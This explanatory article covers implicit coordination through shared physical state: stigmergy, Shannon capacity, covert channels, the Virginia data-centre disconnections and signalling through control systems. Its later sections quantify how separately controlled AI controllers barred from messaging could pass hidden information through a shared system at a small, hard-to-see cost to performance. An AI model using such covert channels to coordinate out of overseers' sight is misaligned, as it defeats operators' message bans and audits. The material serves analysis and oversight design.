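# Coordination Through a Shared Physical Environment Among Separately Controlled Systems

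## What coordination through a shared physical state is

Coordination through a shared physical state is a way for separate agents to adjust their actions to one another without exchanging messages. Each agent changes some physical quantity that the others can measure, and the others respond to the change. The quantity may be the frequency of a power grid, the temperature of a room, the length of a queue at a junction or the number of boxes left in a warehouse. A controller is the device, program or AI system that decides how one piece of equipment acts on such a quantity. Two controllers with no data link can still affect each other through a shared pipe, wire or room, so anyone relying on their independence has to check what signals that connection can carry.

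### Termites and the word stigmergy

Biologists were the first to encounter this kind of coordination. Termites rebuild a damaged nest into a coherent shape although none of them directs the others. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999) describes the two explanations that entomologists had before 1959. William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism with its own laws, but he could not say what those laws were. Étienne Rabaud held that each insect works as if it were alone and that the collective work is only the sum of individual work, which left the coordination unexplained.

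In 1959, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described a mechanism he had found by studying termites rebuilding their nests. A particular arrangement of material triggers a worker to add to it, and the new arrangement triggers the next action, by the same termite or another. Grassé called this stigmergy and defined it, in the English that Dorigo (2000) quotes, as the "stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved". The word combines the Greek *stigma* and *ergon* (work). Grassé translated *stigma* into French as *piqûre*, a sting, in a passage reproduced in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, while Parunak (2005), in *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, prefers "sign". A change in a physical quantity can act as either, provoking a reaction as a sting does or informing whoever can read it as a sign does.

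An experiment on a solitary wasp shows how strongly a structure can affect what its builder does next. *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages: a straight stem 3 cm long, a curve, a flange about 2 cm across, a widening of the flange on one side, and finally the sides of a bell. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment in which a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the wasp had finished the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A hole is the stimulus for stage one, so the wasp started again even though it had already built most of a funnel. It responded to the hole regardless of who had made it, and the same kind of response lets a group of builders work together, since any worker can continue where another stopped.

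Parunak classifies stigmergy in two ways. The first is by whether agents respond to special markers, such as the scent that ants lay down, or to the state of the work itself, which he calls sematectonic stigmergy. The second is by whether they respond to an amount, such as the strength of a scent, or to a kind, such as which of several shapes a corner of the nest has. In infrastructure, agents mostly respond to an amount in the work itself, because pressure or frequency is a single number and is also what the equipment exists to regulate. In road traffic, one of Parunak's everyday examples, drivers choose their routes based on the congestion they see, which changes the congestion that later drivers see.

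### The same loop in machines

Parunak's general description applies unchanged to machines. An agent has sensors, actuators, a program and an internal state that other agents cannot see. The environment has its own dynamics and a state that agents can see. One controller changes the shared state, and a second controller measures the change and acts in response. How long a change lasts depends on the environment. Scent trails fade as the scent evaporates, whereas a stock of goods stays low until somebody refills it.

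*Robotectonics* (Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan, 2026) describes a recent laboratory example. Small wheeled robots drive on a translucent screen while a camera tracks them and a projector draws a fading trail of light behind each one. Two light sensors under each robot measure which side is brighter, and the robot steers by the difference. The cooperation parameter sets how closely a robot follows the light gradient, from 0, where it wanders at random, to 1, where it follows the gradient perfectly. The robots pick up blocks where the light is strong and put them down where it is weak, and raising the parameter made them gather the blocks together. No robot sent another a message or held a plan of the result. The experiment is limited as a model of infrastructure. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the light field existed only because outside equipment tracked every robot and projected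 the trails, whereas a water main needs no such equipment.

### Two pumps on one water main

Suppose pumps A and B stand at different points on the same main. Each has its own controller, which measures the pressure at its pump's outlet and changes the pump's speed to hold that pressure near a target. If both pumps speed up within the same minute, there are at least three possible explanations.

A fire crew may have opened a hydrant. The pressure fell at both outlets and both controllers reacted to the fall. This is a common response: several controllers act alike because they read the same disturbance, and no information passes between them. (The case is slightly idealised, since each pump's reaction also nudges the pressure that the other one measures.)

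A's reservoir may instead have been running low. A's controller slowed its pump to save water, the pressure dropped, and B sped up to compensate. A sped up too once its reservoir had refilled. In this case, B's behaviour did depend on a fact that only A's controller had, but A would have slowed down even if B had not existed. The drop in pressure is a cue, a side effect that other systems can learn something from.

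In the third story, A's controller makes a small, distinctive ripple in the pressure whenever its reservoir is low, because B responds by taking over the load. An engineer may have programmed the ripple, or trial-and-error training may have preserved it because the pair scored better with it. Either way, the ripple is a signal, meaning a change made, or selected by training, because of how others will respond.

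Two tests separate the cases.

| | Would B act differently if only A's private information had been different? | Did A's controller, its designer or its training select the action for its effect on B? |
|---|---|---|
| Common response | No | No |
| Cue | Yes | No |
| Signal | Yes | Yes |

The word "only" matters in the first test because a heatwave could both empty A's reservoir and raise demand across the town. B's speed would then track A's reservoir level even if B got no information from A. The test is therefore to change the reservoir level without changing the weather and see what happens.

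Biologists define signals a little more narrowly. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives a definition by Scott-Phillips in which a signal affects the behaviour of others, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response also evolved. The third condition excludes forced responses. For example, A might raise the pressure so high whenever its reservoir is full that B's controller has to slow down to hold its target. This passes both tests in the table, but B's rule was never shaped to respond to A. The looser definition is more useful for machinery because an engineer has usually fixed B's rule in advance, and a controller that learns to exploit a fixed rule can produce joint behaviour just as well as two controllers that learned together.

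Both tests can be hard to run. A log of the two pumps' speeds may look the same in all three stories. The first test requires an intervention, which is easy in a simulator but awkward on a main that supplies a town. The second requires the history of A's controller, which could come from its code, its training rewards, or a comparison with a version trained where B could not respond. A record of two machines moving together is therefore weak evidence of signalling until someone has ruled out a common cause such as the hydrant.

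### The main as a communication channel

Once B's behaviour depends on A's private information, the water between them carries information as a telegraph wire does, and the same mathematics applies. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, divided a communication system into a source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination. On the main, the source is the level of A's reservoir, the transmitter is A's controller and motor, the channel is the water, the receiver is B's pressure gauge and software, and the destination is the part of B's program that sets the speed. An implicit channel is a physical system that carries information between controllers in this way while doing its ordinary job.

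Shannon also distinguished distortion from noise. Distortion is a fixed operation on the signal, as when a long pipe smooths out quick changes, and a receiver can in principle reverse it. Noise is unpredictable, and no receiver can remove all of it. On the water main, it comes from every tap, toilet and washing machine in town.

The standard model of such a channel is the Gaussian channel. At each use the receiver measures Y = X + Z, where X is the sender's deliberate variation and Z is independent random noise from a bell curve with variance σ². The bell curve is a reasonable choice because, as Tse (2017), in *Lecture 14*, explains, the sum of many small random effects tends towards it, and a town's taps are many small random effects. The model also limits the average power of X, the mean of its square, to some value P. Without a limit the sender could space its levels so far apart that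 noise never confused them, and the capacity would be infinite. On a real main the limit comes from the customers, who will put up with only so much variation in pressure. (How much a controller can signal for a given loss in the quality of its work, its control cost, is a problem with a theory of its own.)

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. For the Gaussian channel it is

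C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits per use,

where P/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the deliberate variation divided by the power of the random variation around it.

A geometric argument shows where the formula comes from. Take n uses in a row and treat the n readings as one point in n-dimensional space. Noise spreads each transmitted pattern into a ball of radius about √(nσ²). Because the sender's power is limited, all the received points lie inside a larger ball of radius √(n(P + σ²)). Dividing the larger volume by the smaller gives an upper limit on how many noise balls fit without overlapping, which is (1 + P/σ²) raised to the power n/2. Each ball can stand for one message. The base-2 logarithm of that number, divided by n, is the formula above, and Xie derives it the same way in lecture notes on information theory. The packing argument gives only an upper limit, but a separate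 proof shows that good codes can approach it.

When the deliberate variation has a tenth of the power of the noise, the ratio is 0.1 and the capacity is ½ log₂(1.1), or 0.069 bit per use. A sender then needs at least 14 or 15 uses for each yes-or-no answer. When the two powers are equal, the ratio is 1 and the capacity is ½ log₂(2), or 0.5 bit per use, so two uses carry one bit.

The number of uses per hour depends on the medium. Under Shannon's sampling theorem, readings spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart completely determine a quantity with no frequencies above W cycles per second. If the pressure in our main can complete at most one full swing every ten minutes, it offers one independent reading every five minutes, or twelve an hour. That gives about 0.8 bit an hour at a ratio of 0.1, and 6 bits an hour at a ratio of 1. These are upper limits under the model's assumptions, and they also require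 that B's controller already has a convention for mapping ripples to meanings.

However small the ratio, the formula gives zero only when the sender's power is exactly zero.

### Covert channels, and what a ban on messages leaves in place

Computer scientists encountered the same fact. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure it leaked nothing to the program's owner. He sorted leaks into three groups: storage that one program can write and another can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". His example of a covert channel was the program's effect on the computer's load. He wrote that such a channel is noisy, but a suitable code can transmit information through it reliably as long as the effect is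 not zero.

Later usage widened the term. In Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the term covers any case in which two programs get around a ban on contact by altering a resource they share, which lets them pass small amounts of data. A water main is a shared resource in this sense. Unlike a covert channel, an implicit channel need not be illicit. Engineers sometimes build one on purpose, and a cue can cross one without anyone intending it.

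Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls on no other program. He dismissed it as impractical because running on a shared machine already affects the other programs there. Isolation is even harder in a physical system. An operator who bans messages between two pumps can cut the data cable and block the radio link, but cannot cut the water main they share, because the pumps exist to move water through it. Giving each pump its own pipe would end the sharing, but then neither pump could back up the other.

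The remaining option is to degrade the channel. Lampson suggested forcing a program's visible effects to follow a pattern set by the customer, though he noted that enforcement might require substantial resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, bounding the channel's capacity requires fewer. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, whereas closing covert channels imposes a direct and unreasonable performance penalty. Both men were writing about the computers of their day, so their argument does not establish how large the penalty would be on a modern grid or pipeline. The trade-off still applies, because pumps that influence each other less generally also support each other less.

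A bound on leakage is of little use unless we know roughly how many bits would do harm. Millen recalls that American evaluation guidelines once treated 100 bits per second as a high leakage rate, because many terminals ran at about that speed. He points out that a valuable secret may be a key of only 512 bits, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second.

### "Separately controlled" and "barred from messaging"

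Two systems are separately controlled when each chooses its actions with its own program, using its own measurements, and no central computer controls both. They may have the same owner and even run identical software. Two copies of one AI model, each running a different pump, are separately controlled, although they are especially prone to common responses because they react similarly to similar readings.

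Controllers are barred from messaging when no data link, shared file or human go-between carries information from one to the other while they operate. They can still measure and alter the shared state. They may also share a convention from before they began operating, because the same manufacturer set them up or the same training run produced them. They can still receive common inputs, such as a clock, a weather forecast or a published electricity price, which can lead them to respond in the same way without either learning anything about the other.

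### Direct authority and advice

An AI system has direct authority over a physical process when its output moves a valve or changes a traffic light without a person approving the step. It advises when an engineer decides whether to apply the output. Google has used both arrangements to cool its data centres. Software from its DeepMind laboratory first recommended settings to the operators, and in 2018 the company announced that the software was setting them directly, under the operators' supervision. Google's Green Light project has proposed changes to traffic-signal timing for city engineers to accept or reject. These are older, well-known cases, not a survey of practice in 2026, and they don't show how often AI systems now have direct authority over grid equipment. An AI system that only advises can still affect the shared state if engineers accept nearly all its recommendations, although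 their review adds some delay and they occasionally refuse.

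## Data centres in Virginia that disconnected together, 2024 to 2026

Three times since 2024, faults on power lines in Northern Virginia have caused many separately controlled data centres to switch from the grid to their own backup power almost together, without communicating with one another. The latest event removed about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid, the largest such transfer that PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator, has experienced.

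### Three line faults

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found in its *Incident Review* (January 2025) that all the lost demand came from data centres and that their own equipment had disconnected it. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each.

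The second event happened on 17 February 2025. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW too, though other accounts give a somewhat larger figure.

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, a drop of just under 4%. In the zone of Dominion Energy, the local utility, the drop was about 22%. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives PJM's account alongside Dominion's preliminary findings, which divide the loss into a first wave of 2,970 MW and a second of 1,099 MW about a minute later. (The waves add up to slightly more than either company's figure for the total.)

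Virginia has an unusual concentration of data centres, but this behaviour also occurs elsewhere. Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025), in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, report 25 losses of load, of 100 to 400 MW each, at cryptocurrency mines in Texas and the eastern United States between late 2023 and early 2025.

### From a brief dip to a long disconnection

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage across the surrounding area until circuit breakers open at both ends of the line. In July 2024, the voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's equipment worked as intended, and the breakers cleared each fault in less than a fifteenth of a second.

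The line's breakers also closed again to try to put the line back into service. Breakers commonly do this after a pause, because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip. The breakers at the two ends made their later attempts at different times, which produced six dips in 82 seconds.

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds | Cause |
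|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclosed |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end reclosed |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end reclosed |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | One end reclosed |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end reclosed |

Every data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, which measures the incoming voltage and takes over when that voltage leaves the range the site's equipment can tolerate. A static supply does this by switching the computers to batteries, which can power them through a short disturbance or until a generator starts. Some sites have one static unit for every 2 to 5 MW of load, while others have a 3 to 4 kW unit in each rack. When the grid voltage returns to normal, a static supply normally returns the load to the grid quickly, so the grid loses it only briefly.

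A diesel rotary supply has a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. After a voltage dip, it does not quickly return the load to the grid, and staff typically have to reconnect it manually. Two sites that respond to the same dip can therefore return to the grid at very different times.

Neither design explains most of the lasting loss in 2024. NERC learned from the owners that many sites also count dips. A typical rule moves the site to backup power after three dips within one minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours.

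No one-minute period in the sequence contained more than four dips, so a counting rule that required five would not have disconnected any data centres. The utility had set its reclosing schedule to restore the line, and the data centres had set their counters to protect computers from an unreliable supply. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they turned a fault on one line into a loss of demand at dozens of sites.

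In 2026, the first wave of disconnections came 24 seconds after the initial fault, when the breakers had already tried three times to reclose the line. That timing would fit a counting rule, but the preliminary findings state only that the transfer was probably due to how the sites handle voltage disturbances. Customers returned their load to the grid within 30 minutes.

### What the grid did

When demand disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers use, and the frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because less power flows through the lines. In 2024, the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise the voltage when connected.

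In 2026, the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, about twice as far above the normal 60 hertz as in 2024. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes; NERC's standard allows 30. On Dominion's network, automatic protection and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and operators connected two reactors to lower the voltage. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. The grid could absorb a loss of demand of this size, but the loss was about two and a half times that of 2024.

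### A common response, then perhaps a cue

The 2024 event almost certainly fails the first test for communication, because the sites were all responding to the same faulted line and no site's behaviour depended on another's private information. If one data centre had been running an urgent job and its staff had therefore raised its limit from three dips to ten, its neighbours would still have measured the same six dips and disconnected at the third. Each site's disconnection slightly changes the voltage that the others measure, but the largest of the 60 load points accounted for only 85 MW of the 1,500 MW.

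The second wave in 2026 is a harder case. According to PJM Inside Lines, the first group's disconnection raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the second group to disconnect. If so, the second group's behaviour depended on the first group's equipment settings. Had those settings been more tolerant, the voltage would have risen less and the second group might have stayed connected. This dependence passes the first test, at least for the first group taken together, and makes the rise in voltage a cue.

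The high voltage measured at a site did not show which other sites had disconnected or why, and the site's protection responded only to the voltage reading. The breakers made their last two attempts to reclose the line 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, so some sites in that wave may have been reacting to further voltage dips instead. A simulation could test this by repeating the same line faults while keeping the first group connected. If the second wave did not occur in the simulation, the first group's disconnection caused the actual one.

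Nothing in the record suggests that the sites signalled to one another, and their similar settings have an ordinary explanation. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, gives it in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary written in a personal capacity for POWER Magazine. Switching to a battery costs a site almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive, so designers chose cautious thresholds. The industry then copied its reference designs from one campus to the next. The sites were therefore already similar before the faults because of shared engineering practice, and they did not need to communicate during the event.

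### Why acting together is weak evidence of communication

If each of 60 sites had a one-in-a-hundred chance of switching to backup power in any given minute, independently of the rest, the chance that all 60 would switch in the same minute would be 0.01⁶⁰, or one in 10¹²⁰. Load records showing all 60 switching together would therefore be strong evidence that the sites did not act independently. They would still give little reason to conclude that the sites communicated, because all the sites measured the same voltage.

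The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

P(all switch together, given signalling) / P(all switch together, given no signalling).

A dip to a third of normal voltage crosses the threshold for disconnecting at nearly every site, so the probability that the sites disconnect together is close to 1 whether or not they are signalling. The ratio of those two probabilities is therefore also close to 1, and seeing the sites disconnect together should hardly change an observer's opinion about whether they were signalling. If the sites had no common input, the probability without signalling would be tiny and the ratio would be very large.

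One possible correction for this is to compare each site's behaviour with the voltage it measured. If the voltage fully explains every disconnection, the sites did not need a separate data link. But the comparison cannot rule out signalling through the grid itself, because such a signal would be part of the measured voltage. The investigator therefore also has to establish what caused the voltage changes. NERC could do this for 2024 because each of the six dips matched either the original failure or a breaker reclosing, which showed that the whole pattern the data centres responded to came from the utility's line.

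In the same events, the data centres disconnected together without communicating, so a ban on messages between them would not have kept any of the load on the grid. A central operator with a switch at each of the 60 load points could have removed at most the same 1,500 MW.

The data centres disconnected together because they had similar settings and responded to the same line failure, so no information had to pass between them. Without such information, they could not have jointly chosen another moment to disconnect, or acted on a fact known to only one of them, as pump B does when it responds to the level of A's reservoir.

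### New rules for staying connected

NERC and PJM have focused on how sites respond to a disturbance. After the 2024 event, NERC advised grid operators to obtain models of how large loads behave, study how much demand a fault could remove, and consider that loss when they configure automatic reclosing. It also warned that a large block of demand can cause another disturbance if it reconnects all at once.

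Binding rules took longer. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computational loads by 31 December. NERC (2026) published drafts for comment that cover connection studies, operating data, coordination of protection equipment and monitoring of disturbances. Better monitoring would help with the tests above, which depend on knowing what each site measured and when it acted. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the rules would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November.

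NERC's first set of standards does not specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must tolerate. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027. PJM has moved sooner, with a filing dated 16 November (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called the pattern of disconnections "unsustainable" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026).

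PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), written in September, would require a site to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when the voltage is below 50% of normal, and for at least half a second when it is between 50% and 80%. The site could reduce its consumption during a deep dip, but would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The longest dip in 2024 lasted 66 milliseconds, about a quarter of the shortest period in the draft.

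The draft would also forbid sites to disconnect just because they had counted a certain number of dips. If a site's equipment could not work without such a rule, the site would still have to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, just enough to cover the 2024 sequence. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, report that individual utilities' rules vary. Dominion requires sites to withstand at least six reclosing attempts, whereas American Electric Power requires only two consecutive voltage disturbances. A site that disconnected at the third dip, as many did in 2024, could satisfy American Electric Power's rule.

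The new requirements are hardest to apply to existing sites. Texas has exempted many of them, while PJM would give most until November 2027 or a year after they begin operating, whichever is later, to comply. Savalia supports such rules in a commentary but warns that some changes involve firmware that suppliers never meant customers to adjust, others need several years of redesign, and some installed equipment cannot comply. Sites could also use different thresholds and delays so that fewer of them disconnect at once, but this would not make any site more tolerant of a voltage dip.

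## Two controllers acting on one system: the theory of signalling through control

The data centres in Virginia disconnected together without learning anything from one another. Since 1968, control theorists have studied a different case, in which one controller knows something useful and can pass it on only by changing the state of the system they both act on. They measure how much this signalling raises the control cost, a measure of how badly a controller does its ordinary job.

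### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen described a problem with two controllers and two moves. A system starts in a state x₀, a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds an amount u₁, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller measures y = x₁ + z, where z is random noise with variance 1, and subtracts an amount u₂ to bring the state as close to zero as it can. What remains is x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The two controllers share one cost, which Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, write as the average of

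k²u₁² + x₂².

The constant k sets the penalty on the first controller's effort. The second controller can subtract any amount without penalty, but it cannot determine exactly how much to subtract. The first controller has that information, but it incurs a penalty whenever it moves the state.

When a single controller sees the whole state, the best rule for a cost like this is linear, meaning that it multiplies the measurement by a fixed number. Witsenhausen found a nonlinear rule for his two controllers that beats every linear one, so the problem became known as Witsenhausen's counterexample.

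In the usual benchmark, k = 0.2 and σ₀ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, x₁ probably lies between −10 and 10. A reading of 3.1 might come from a state of 2.4 or 3.9, and the second controller's average squared error is 0.96, almost as large as the variance of the noise.

Now suppose the first controller moves every positive state to +4 and every negative state to −4. If the second controller reads 3.1, the state is almost certainly +4, so it subtracts 4, leaving zero. It confuses the two values only if the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 30,000 attempts. The rule discards most of the first controller's information, since starting states of 1 and 7 both become 4. But the second controller doesn't need to know the starting state, because it only has to cancel the current one.

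Working out the cost function for each rule gives these figures:

| Rule at k = 0.2, σ₀ = 5 | Cost of effort | Cost of what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two values, +4 and −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

The best linear rule shrinks the state by about 4% and leaves the second controller to guess the state. Shrinking it by 96% gives exactly the same total of effort and estimation error, because the extra effort cancels out the reduction in error. The two-value rule uses far more effort than the 4% rule, but its total is less than half as large.

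Using more than two values lowers the cost further, because each starting state then has less distance to move. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, searched for rules without assuming their shape and reached 0.1669, the lowest cost known at the time. The good rules that such searches find look like staircases with slightly sloping steps, according to the survey of earlier work in Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust's *Joint Communication and Control*.

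The gap widens when effort is lightly penalized and the starting state is very uncertain. Grover and colleagues report that at k = 0.01 and σ₀ = 500, the best linear rule has a loss close to 1, while a rule that moves the state to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, 9.92 apart, has a loss of 0.00089. They also proved that no rule can have a loss below 0.00032 at this setting, so the evenly spaced rule is within a factor of three of the best possible.

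Nobody has found the exact optimum in more than fifty years. Signalling is worthwhile only at some settings, and *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) addresses the narrower question of where linear rules are optimal.

### Doyle's objection

After discussions at a symposium at MIT in November 2009, the control theorist John Doyle questioned whether the problem had practical relevance. An engineer who wants two controllers to share information can usually install a communication link. Rotkowitz and Lall had already shown that if the link is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, the best controllers are linear, and the controllers don't need to signal through the system.

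Grover and Sahai (2010) replied in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that no real link between the controllers is perfect, and that the problem stays difficult with an imperfect one. They cited work by Martins, who found cases in which a nonlinear rule that ignores the link beats linear rules that use it.

A linear rule wastes the link between the controllers because it sends the state itself, and most of that message repeats coarse information that the second controller can already read from its own noisy measurement. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) proposes sending only the part that the noise hides, so that the link and the physical system carry different parts of the message and work better together than either would alone. Suppose the first controller moves the state to one of a row of evenly spaced values, coloured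 alternately red and blue, and sends the colour over a one-bit link. The second controller then has to choose only among values of that colour, which lie twice as far apart. This lets the first controller halve the spacing, which halves the distance it has to move the state and cuts the penalty on its effort to about a quarter.

Doyle also doubted the way the problem measures cost. Rotkowitz had judged rules by the worst possible ratio of cost to the size of the random disturbances, with no limit on that size, and linear rules are optimal by that measure. Grover and Sahai answered that engineers normally know roughly how large the noise gets, and that this knowledge is enough to make signalling worthwhile. If the noise never exceeds some bound a, the first controller can move the state to the nearest multiple of 2a. This moves the state by at most a, so the first controller's cost is at most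 k²a², and the second controller never makes a mistake. With k = 0.01 and noise spread evenly between −√3 and √3, the total cost is at most 0.0003, however uncertain the starting state. Grover and Sahai proved that rules of this kind can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, in the worst case as well as on average.

The argument about installing a link assumes that the engineer is free to install one. Where a rule forbids links, any information that passes between the controllers has to go through the system itself. Witsenhausen's cost function counts only effort and the remaining deviation, with no reward for communicating, yet the lowest-cost control rules known involve signalling. Optimizing only for low joint cost, whether by design or by training, could therefore produce signalling without anyone asking for it.

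### How many bits a loss of control buys

Witsenhausen's problem ends after two moves, whereas most equipment runs continuously. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, calculated how fast a controller can send information through a system that it is regulating all the time. In the simplest version, the system has one state and the controller has one input:

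x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.

The control cost is the long-run average of Fx² + Gu². The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_t | The state at step t, as a deviation from its target |
| u_t | The controller's action |
| A | The share of a deviation that would persist to the next step if the controller did nothing |
| B | How far one unit of action moves the state |
| w_t and Ψ | The random disturbance at each step, and its variance |
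| F and G | The cost of one unit of squared deviation, and of one unit of squared action |
| K | The strength of the best control rule, u_t = −Kx_t |
| Γ | The total future cost that one unit of squared deviation causes under the best rule |
| J* | The lowest possible average cost, which equals ΓΨ |
| V | The extra average cost that the controller may cause by signalling |

To send a message, the controller adds a small term s_t to its best action, so that u_t = −Kx_t + s_t. The values of s come from a code, but they look like random noise to anyone who does not have the code. The state then moves according to

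x_{t+1} = (A − BK)x_t + Bs_t + w_t.

An observer who has measured x_t and knows A, B and K can predict the first term on the right. Subtracting this prediction from the next measurement leaves

y_t = Bs_t + w_t,

which is the Gaussian channel that Shannon analysed, with Bs as the deliberate variation and the ordinary disturbance as the noise.

The remaining step is to find how strong s can be. If s has variance φ, it adds Gφ to the cost of effort and B²Γφ to the cost of deviations, so a budget of V allows φ = V/(B²Γ + G). The signal-to-noise ratio is B²φ/Ψ. Substituting for φ and using J* = ΓΨ gives the capacity:

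C(V) = ½ log₂(1 + V/(J* + GΨ/B²)) bits per step.

The term GΨ/B² is the effort that the controller would spend if it had to produce the disturbance w itself.

Chen and Gunduz also proved that no other way of choosing the actions carries more information for the same loss in control performance. A designer can therefore leave the best controller as it is and add a signal. In a footnote, they credit the same form of rule to earlier researchers, who did not give a formula for the capacity.

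The formula is simplest when control effort is not penalized, so that G = 0. The best rule then cancels the whole predicted deviation at every step, and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + V/J*).

| Rise in control cost | Bits per step | Bits per hour at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0072 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.069 | about 250 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1,800 |

A 10% rise in cost is hard to see in the state. The cost depends on the square of the deviation, so the typical deviation grows by only about 5%, for example from 0.20 to 0.21 units. The signalling rate depends as much on the length of a step as on the cost. If the controller acts once a minute instead of once a second, the same 10% rise lets it signal about 4 bits an hour.

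The signalling rate for a given percentage rise above J* does not depend on how noisy the system is. Doubling Ψ also doubles J*, so a 10% rise still allows 0.069 bit per step, although the absolute rise is larger. An operator who tolerates a fixed percentage of lost performance therefore allows the same signalling capacity whether the noise is low or high.

Penalizing effort lowers the signalling rate. If A, B, F, G and Ψ all equal 1, then Γ and J* are both 1.618, and the denominator in the formula is 2.618. A 10% rise in cost then allows 0.043 bit per step, or about 156 bits an hour, compared with 250 without the penalty.

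With several states and inputs, the controller should put most of its signal into the movements that carry the most information per unit of control cost. In Chen and Gunduz's general formula, the capacity is infinite if the observer can see some movement and neither that movement nor the effort behind it adds to the control cost. No actual system offers an infinite rate, because real equipment can move only so far and real sensors have noise. But a bound on control cost does not prevent signalling through a quantity that the cost leaves out. Someone auditing two controllers would therefore need to list everything that both can measure, including quantities that have no target.

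### When only one controller knows the target

*The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) studies a message that matters to the control task, unlike the message in the 2025 result. A leader and a follower have to bring a system to a target state at the lowest total cost, but only the leader knows the target. Both measure the state perfectly, and they have no direct communication link.

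Their scheme repeats a short cycle:

1. The follower starts with an estimate of zero, which is the average of all the possible targets.
2. Both controllers steer according to the follower's current estimate, and the leader adds a signal proportional to the error in that estimate.
3. Both measure the new state and subtract the motion they had predicted, which leaves the signal plus the disturbance.
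4. The follower corrects its estimate. The leader does the same calculation, so it knows the new estimate and can send the error that remains.

The method adapts an older scheme by Elias for channels in which the sender observes exactly what the receiver gets. Such feedback usually requires a return link, but the leader needs none here because both controllers measure the same state.

When the target is a single number, each step divides the variance of the follower's error by 1 + r, where r is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1, the variance halves at every step. At a ratio of 0.1, the follower needs about 15 steps to halve its typical error. A channel with a capacity of 0.069 bit per step takes the same number of steps to carry one bit.

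Chen and Gündüz proved that the error also shrinks towards zero when the target has several components, as long as the leader's signal never falls below a minimum strength. If the leader cannot push the system in every direction, it sends the target's components one at a time, and the error shrinks over each full round.

They then simulated two systems with four state variables each, averaging the results over 50 runs. In the first system, the leader could reach the target alone, but the cost was typically more than twice that with a perfect link, which gave the follower the target at the start. In the second, the leader could not reach the target without help, and a follower without information about the target steered towards zero, leaving the state far from the target. In both systems, signalling brought the cost close to that with a perfect link.

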